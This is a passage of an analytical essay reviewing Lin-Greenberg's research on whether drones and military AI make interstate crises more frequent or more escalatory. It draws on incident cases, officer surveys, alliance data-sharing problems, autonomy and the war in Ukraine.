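Israel's responses to the reported shootdowns of a crewed jet and a drone differed more sharply. In February 2018, Syria shot down an Israeli F-16. The pilot survived, but Israel bombed radar and missile sites across Syria. According to Lin-Greenberg's dissertation, the strikes reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences, although the title of the article it cites gives the figure as "nearly half". When Sudan said it had shot down an Israeli drone in 2015, Israel took no visible action.

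Syria borders Israel, and its missiles threatened every later Israeli flight over the country, so Israel had a military reason to destroy them that did not apply in distant Sudan. The 2018 clash also began with a drone. According to the Israeli military, Iran flew it into Israel from a Syrian base that morning, Israel launched a raid in response, and Syria hit the F-16 during the raid. The case supports the claim that losing a crewed aircraft provokes a heavy response, but it also shows that a drone can set off such a clash.

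Iran's downing of an American Global Hawk in June 2019 is the best-known recent case. Schleusener writes that the absence of casualties made it politically easier for Washington to absorb the loss. A low price cannot explain the restraint, as it might for a Predator, because the Global Hawk is more expensive. President Trump said the next day that he had called off strikes on three sites ten minutes before they were due, because the expected 150 deaths would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. His reasoning almost exactly matches Lin-Greenberg's argument about proportion, but the episode also shows how close a drone loss can come to causing an attack.

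### Adding up more frequent and less dangerous incidents

The total effect depends on how much more common incidents become and how much less likely each one is to escalate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rivals have ten incidents a decade involving crewed aircraft, each with an 8 percent chance of escalating, for an expected 0.8 escalations. If drones replace the crewed aircraft and produce 40 incidents with a 1 percent chance each, the expected number falls to 0.4. At 3 percent each, it rises to 1.2. With four times as many incidents, the expected number falls only if each is less than a quarter as likely to escalate.

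This assumes that drones replace every crewed flight. If the ten crewed incidents continue alongside the 40 drone incidents, even the 1 percent risk brings the total to 1.2. The overall effect therefore depends heavily on whether drones replace crewed missions or add to them, and Lin-Greenberg's experiments do not settle that.

In his surveys of the 78 officers, about 10 percent would have shot down the intruding jet and 51 percent the drone. In the shootdown survey, 57 percent favoured an airstrike when the rival had killed a pilot and 21 percent when it had destroyed a drone. Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate that 6 percent of crewed intrusions and 11 percent of drone intrusions would lead to an airstrike.

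This is not a forecast. The intruder was armed and near a base, while the aircraft in the shootdown survey was unarmed and in international airspace, and a single airstrike is far from a war. The wargames also suggest the opposite, since no drone team recommended a strike. But the surveys alone do not establish that sending a drone is safer than sending a crew, because although each lost drone is less provocative, officers were also much more willing to shoot one down.

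Alnajar also complains that Lin-Greenberg never says whether drones, by making conflict "more frequent" but "less escalatory", raise or lower violence overall, so they may simply produce more low-level violence. Yet the book's policy advice, which includes reconsidering restrictions on drone exports, reads as if the evidence covered whole conflicts.

Alnajar also points to a concession missing from the caveats to that advice. Lin-Greenberg writes that drones "reduce the bargaining range" within which rivals can settle peacefully. This follows from the same cost-benefit view of war as the initiation argument. If two states dispute territory worth 100 to each, and the first has a 60 percent chance of winning a war that would cost each side 15, the first would accept any share above 45 and the second would give up anything below 75. If drones cut the cost of fighting to 5 each, the range shrinks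 to between 55 and 65. A deal is still possible, but a smaller misjudgement can now prevent it. This could make a dispute harder to resolve even if every drone incident within it stays small.

The book's systematic cases end in May 2022. As Alnajar notes, it mentions Iran's April 2024 drone and missile attack on Israel only in passing, and most of Israel's war with Hezbollah that autumn and Russia's drone bombardment of Ukrainian cities fall outside the analysis. Omitting the bombardment of Ukraine is a weak objection, because Lin-Greenberg's theory is about crises short of war. The Iranian attack matters more because it was a direct attack by one state on another using only uncrewed weapons, the kind of case needed to assess the argument about honour.

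Lin-Greenberg's claims are more modest than his publisher's and fit the evidence better. The publisher says he has "conclusively" proved that drones are far less destabilising than people commonly argue. In passages quoted by MIT News, he calls his predictions "probabilistic rather than deterministic" and writes that the remote revolution "does not suggest that drones prevent war". He also acknowledges that leaders may start using drones against targets whose loss would provoke a major response.

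### Russian drones over NATO territory

Russia's flights into NATO airspace in 2025 came after the cases Lin-Greenberg studied systematically, but they broadly follow the pattern he describes. In November, MIT News reported that Russia had frequently flown drones into NATO territory and that NATO countries typically tried to shoot them down. When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace in September, NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down. The incident led to the expulsion of a Russian diplomat.

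Lin-Greenberg told MIT News that in many cases where states use drones, "we don't see that escalation". That has been true of these incidents so far. But interceptors can escort a jet out of a country's airspace, while a drone may not respond to them and may be carrying explosives. The diplomatic reactions were more alike than the military ones. After drones crossed its border in September, Poland requested consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which members use when they feel threatened. Estonia did the same after the jet incursion.

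Russia's lack of retaliation is weak evidence of restraint, because many of the drones it launches towards Ukraine are built for one-way flights, so it would have lost them anyway. The loss of a large reconnaissance drone that Russia expected to get back would be a better test. So would a drone killing people in a NATO country, because the absence of a Russian pilot would do little to limit NATO's anger.

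## Artificial intelligence, alliances and crisis decisions

Poland and Estonia responded to Russia's incursions in 2025 by consulting their NATO allies. Consultation takes time and depends on governments trusting one another. In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, Lin-Greenberg (2020) argued that military AI would leave allies less time to consult and make them trust each other less. He based this argument on alliance theory and historical examples, and offered it as a framework for later research to test. He used "alliance" for anything from a treaty organisation to a temporary coalition, and expected looser groups to have more trouble because they share fewer institutions.

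Most of the AI Lin-Greenberg has in mind does routine work, such as picking out vehicles in satellite images. He argues that this AI could make it harder for allied forces to fight together and for their governments to agree on what to do.

### Fighting together

Allies find it hard to divide up the work of a military operation when only some of them have the right equipment. During NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, many members had few precision-guided bombs or lacked the training to use them, so a few countries carried out most of the campaign. Lin-Greenberg expects AI to create a similar divide. He cites a ranking of how prepared governments are to use AI, in which the United States, Britain and Germany scored well and Spain, Turkey and Montenegro scored lower.

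Public opinion can limit even a wealthy ally's use of military AI. In a survey Lin-Greenberg cites, 74 percent of South Koreans and 72 percent of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52 percent of Americans. Both countries host large numbers of US troops, and their governments might not let an ally use such weapons on their territory. Engineers can also refuse to work on military projects. Google ended its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone video, after its employees protested.

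Sharing training data is a harder problem for allies. An image classifier has to learn to recognise missile sites from many pictures of known sites, and one ally may have far better pictures of a shared rival than the others do. Allies usually share finished intelligence reports, which leave out how they obtained the information. But training an AI system may require the raw files, which can reveal exactly what a country's satellites and sensors can detect.

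Governments also worry about what their partners will do with information they share. The United States limited what it told South Vietnam because it feared communist sympathisers would pass it on. Turkey may have used intelligence meant for operations against Islamic State to target Kurdish forces in Syria. Even willing allies find it hard to share data because they store it in different formats on separate classified networks. In 2020 the US military was still struggling to combine its own drone video.

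Rivals can "poison" an alliance's shared data by inserting false examples, so that a system trained on the data learns to make mistakes. Researchers have used this method to make an algorithm mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. An attacker needs access to only one ally's database to affect a system that all the allies use. If each of ten allies had a 2 percent chance of being breached, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one breach would be about 18 percent.

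A rival could also use AI to fake an order from an allied commander. In 2019, criminals cloned the voice of a British energy executive and persuaded an employee to transfer hundreds of thousands of dollars. Lin-Greenberg thinks multinational forces are especially vulnerable to this trick, because officers who have rarely worked together may not know what a genuine order from an ally sounds like.

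### Deciding together

In one of Lin-Greenberg's examples, an AI system detects a rival preparing to move mobile missile launchers out of their garrison during a crisis. Allied leaders may disagree about how to respond, and the launchers will be much harder to find once they disperse.

In a hypothetical case, the launchers take three hours to disperse. Analysts searching satellite images by hand notice the movement after four hours, when it is too late to strike. An AI system flags it after ten minutes, leaving two hours and 50 minutes. That is enough time for a single government that needs an hour to decide, but not for four governments that each need an hour and consult one after another.

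Lin-Greenberg's description of this as AI compressing the time for decisions is only partly right. In the example, faster detection gives the allies more time, since without it they would have learned of the movement too late to act. The difficulty is that they now have to make a decision by a deadline. A rival's use of AI does shorten the time available, because it speeds up the rival's planning and attacks.

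The allies would also spend some of those three hours arguing about the warning itself. The country that owns the satellite might have the original images while the others have only a summary. None of them could check how the system reached its conclusion, because the neural networks behind much modern AI give little insight into how they produce their results. A fake video might then appear in which one ally's president says the country will not fight. Allies already fear that their partners will abandon them or drag them into an unwanted war, and Lin-Greenberg expects rivals to use AI-generated disinformation to feed both fears.

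He cites a 2018 survey to show that allies trust AI to different degrees. In Japan, 13 percent of respondents said they trusted it, compared with 17 percent in South Korea, 21 percent in Canada, 25 percent in the United States, 34 percent in Spain, 40 percent in Poland and 43 percent in Turkey. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, and it measured the public's trust in AI in general, not generals' trust in a targeting system. Spain and Turkey were also among the countries he listed as less prepared, which suggests that trust and capability need not go together.

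Striking the launchers in time could be worse than missing the deadline. If the rival is moving them because it fears an attack, a strike could start a war that neither side wanted. Lin-Greenberg mostly treats slow consultation as a weakness because he is writing here about how alliances operate, but an ally that insists on more discussion can also prevent escalation in a crisis.

### His remedies and their precedents

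Lin-Greenberg thinks allies can overcome these problems because they have handled similar ones before. He recommends that they first agree in writing on which tasks they will use AI for, starting with the least controversial. A US agreement with Singapore, for example, focused on humanitarian assistance and disaster relief.

His best precedent for data sharing is the 1946 signals intelligence agreement between Britain and the United States. It required each side to hand over its raw intercepts "continuously, currently, and without request", and AI systems need this kind of material. But the two countries were exceptionally close, and a large alliance would find it much harder to reach such an agreement.

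He also suggests a cryptographic technique called secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a result without showing one another their data. In a simple version, each ally splits a secret number into random pieces and gives one piece to each partner. Each partner adds up the pieces it holds and publishes only that sum. Together, the sums give the total without revealing anyone's number. An alliance could use more elaborate versions to identify targets from several members' intelligence. Because the technique hides the data without checking that it is true, it could make poisoned data harder to notice.

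Common formats would also help. NATO already has standards for thousands of systems and procedures, from refuelling equipment to satellite images. In Afghanistan, troops from more than three dozen countries used separate computer systems and had no common picture for tasks such as coordinating artillery, so NATO built them a shared network. Lin-Greenberg concedes that linking computers is a very different task from building AI systems that work together.

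He draws his precedents for faster decisions from NATO's experience with shrinking warning times. Before 1978, analysts thought the Soviet Union and its allies would need 30 days to prepare an invasion of Western Europe, leaving NATO's leaders about a week to choose a response. As Soviet-bloc forces improved, those estimates fell to 14 and four days respectively. NATO gave senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures, improved its communications and held more exercises. When it later developed missile defences, it considered letting lower-level commanders fire interceptors without first consulting political leaders.

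Lin-Greenberg proposes similar advance authority for responding to attacks at "machine speed". The precedents support this only for defensive actions, such as raising the alert level or intercepting an incoming missile, and not for striking launchers near their garrison, which would hit the rival's territory. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that junior officers might use force against their governments' wishes, and that delegation would give rivals more opportunities for deception.

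His other suggestions include training AI specialists, setting up agencies to detect fake videos and adding AI to allied wargames. He notes that expertise can also give a small country influence, as Estonia's knowledge of cyber warfare did in NATO.

In 2025 NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System, American software that uses AI to help commanders combine intelligence and select targets. A common system reduces the problem of incompatible formats, but members still do not have to share their raw data, and they all depend on the same software.

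AI-assisted targeting has also moved from exercises to war. In 2019, the head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command was not yet willing to rely on AI even to analyse drone video. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Ukrainian forces using AI to analyse drone footage, recognise and track targets, and guide drones over the last stretch of a flight. CSIS found that such systems typically do not find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves.

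### Trusting a machine's advice

Lin-Greenberg ended the 2020 article by asking whether national security officials trust information from AI more or less than information from other sources. In *Algorithms and Influence* (2022), he and the political scientist Michael Horowitz used survey experiments with US national security practitioners to study AI in crisis decisions, both when their own side uses it and when a rival does. AI could make escalation more likely if officials trust their own system too much and act on a false warning, but less likely if they think a rival's system malfunctioned and so might decide not to retaliate.

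For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task, with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were more likely to rely on it too much, a tendency called automation bias. This tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

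If officials behave the same way, a short introduction to AI could make matters worse by giving them confidence without much understanding. That would support Lin-Greenberg's call for real specialists. But these respondents were members of the public identifying objects, a very different situation from a cabinet deciding whether to strike.

### Would restraint extend to autonomous weapons?

An autonomous drone has no crew to lose, so the restraint seen with remotely controlled drones should in principle extend to it. In Shulman's *Of Arms and Algorithms*, Lin-Greenberg said that AI and drones give states "a way to interact, even forcefully, while still avoiding conflict".

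The effect of autonomy on escalation depends on which decision a state automates. In Lin-Greenberg's three-move game, autonomous navigation changes only how the drone flies its mission. An air defence system that fires by itself replaces the rival's decision to shoot, and a drone that automatically attacks whoever fires on it replaces the sender's decision to retaliate. Automating retaliation would remove the step that limits escalation in his theory.

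Autonomy also makes it harder to judge intent. In 2020 Lin-Greenberg asked what would happen if a rival blamed an attack on "a flawed algorithm", and whether air defence crews should treat an autonomous drone that enters their airspace differently from a crewed aircraft. He found almost no guidance in existing law or military doctrine, and he left both questions open.

Blaming an attack on a software malfunction could help calm a crisis. If both governments want to avoid war, the excuse lets the attacker back down without admitting aggression and gives the victim a reason not to retaliate. But a state that attacked on purpose can make the same claim. If one attack in ten is caused by a malfunction and every attacker blames the software, the victim learns nothing from the claim, and the chance of a malfunction is still 10 percent.

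The attacker could make its claim more believable by making a sacrifice, such as releasing the system's records and grounding the rest of the fleet. If 80 percent of states with a real malfunction would do this, but only 5 percent of deliberate attackers would, the chance that the attack was an accident rises to 64 percent once the attacker does so. The records would also reveal how the weapon works, so even an innocent government might refuse to release them.

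Lin-Greenberg (2024) gives a more general reason for optimism in *Wars Are Not Accidents*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. He argues that leaders rarely end up in wars they did not choose, because they usually find a way to step back. After Soviet forces shot down an American aircraft over Cuba in 1962, President Kennedy held off retaliating. In 1983 the Soviet Union mobilised forces after mistaking a NATO exercise for preparations for a nuclear strike, and senior American commanders chose not to respond.

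He finds similar restraint in recent crises. Before Iran launched drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024, it threatened an attack publicly, warned governments in the region and signalled that it did not want a full-scale war. Israel and its partners had nearly two weeks to prepare and shot down most of the weapons. Israel then struck a single radar, doing so little damage that Iran could play down the attack at home.

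He does not discuss AI or autonomous weapons in the essay, and his examples only partly support extending its argument to them. In each case, people had time to doubt the first report, send messages or choose a smaller response. Kennedy could hold back because no automated system had already retaliated for him. Leaders misjudge one another even when they have time to think. According to Lin-Greenberg, Israel expected only minor retaliation when it attacked Iran's embassy in Damascus that April, but faced hundreds of drones and missiles.

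The essay is also hard to reconcile with one of his remedies from 2020, giving commanders advance authority to respond at machine speed. In the essay he credits leaders with preventing war, but this remedy would leave them out of the first decisions. The two positions are compatible if the authority covers only defence, such as intercepting missiles.

Pessimists think the time for restraint is disappearing. An article in War on the Rocks, an online strategy magazine, lists faster decisions, less human control, vulnerable networks and disinformation among the conditions that could lead nuclear powers into an unintended war. Such a war could start with an accident, a deliberate act that a rival finds more threatening than intended, or "catalytic" escalation, in which a third party provokes two others into conflict.

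James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, makes a related argument in *Inadvertent Escalation in the Age of Intelligence Machines* (2022). He draws on Cold War research into how a conventional conflict can turn nuclear without either side planning it, and argues that AI could add to the mutual fear and confusion that cause this. If AI makes the missile launchers easier to find, for example, the rival may fear losing them and move or fire them sooner, even if the allies never intended to strike.

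This is a serious objection to relying on the past record, because the speed of AI would change the conditions behind that record. But it describes ways a war could start without showing how likely they are. Machines can also slow escalation. Researchers writing for Harvard's Belfer Center warn that relying too heavily on AI for decisions could cause unintended clashes and leave less time for diplomacy, but they also describe automated warning systems that pause an attack when they detect signs of risk.

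Ukraine offers the most experience with these weapons. Lin-Greenberg (2025) called Ukraine's smart munitions "a warning about the future of warfare" in the title of an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported that drones with machine vision still could not tell targets apart without human help. By August 2026, Ukraine was using AI-enabled drones against Russian supply lines well behind the front, according to The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026).

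People have kept the final decision partly because the systems make mistakes. An interviewee in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* said that software had once classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the error persuaded those involved not to leave such decisions to a machine. Ukraine may not keep this limit for long. *Militaries are going autonomous, but will AI lead to new wars* quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's deputy prime minister, as saying, "We strive for full autonomy."

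The war shows that malfunctions are a practical problem, but it provides little evidence about restraint because Russia and Ukraine are already fighting. A new version of Lin-Greenberg's wargame could test restraint better by comparing teams that lose a piloted drone with teams that lose an autonomous one. A second scenario could have players respond to an attack that the rival blames on its own software.
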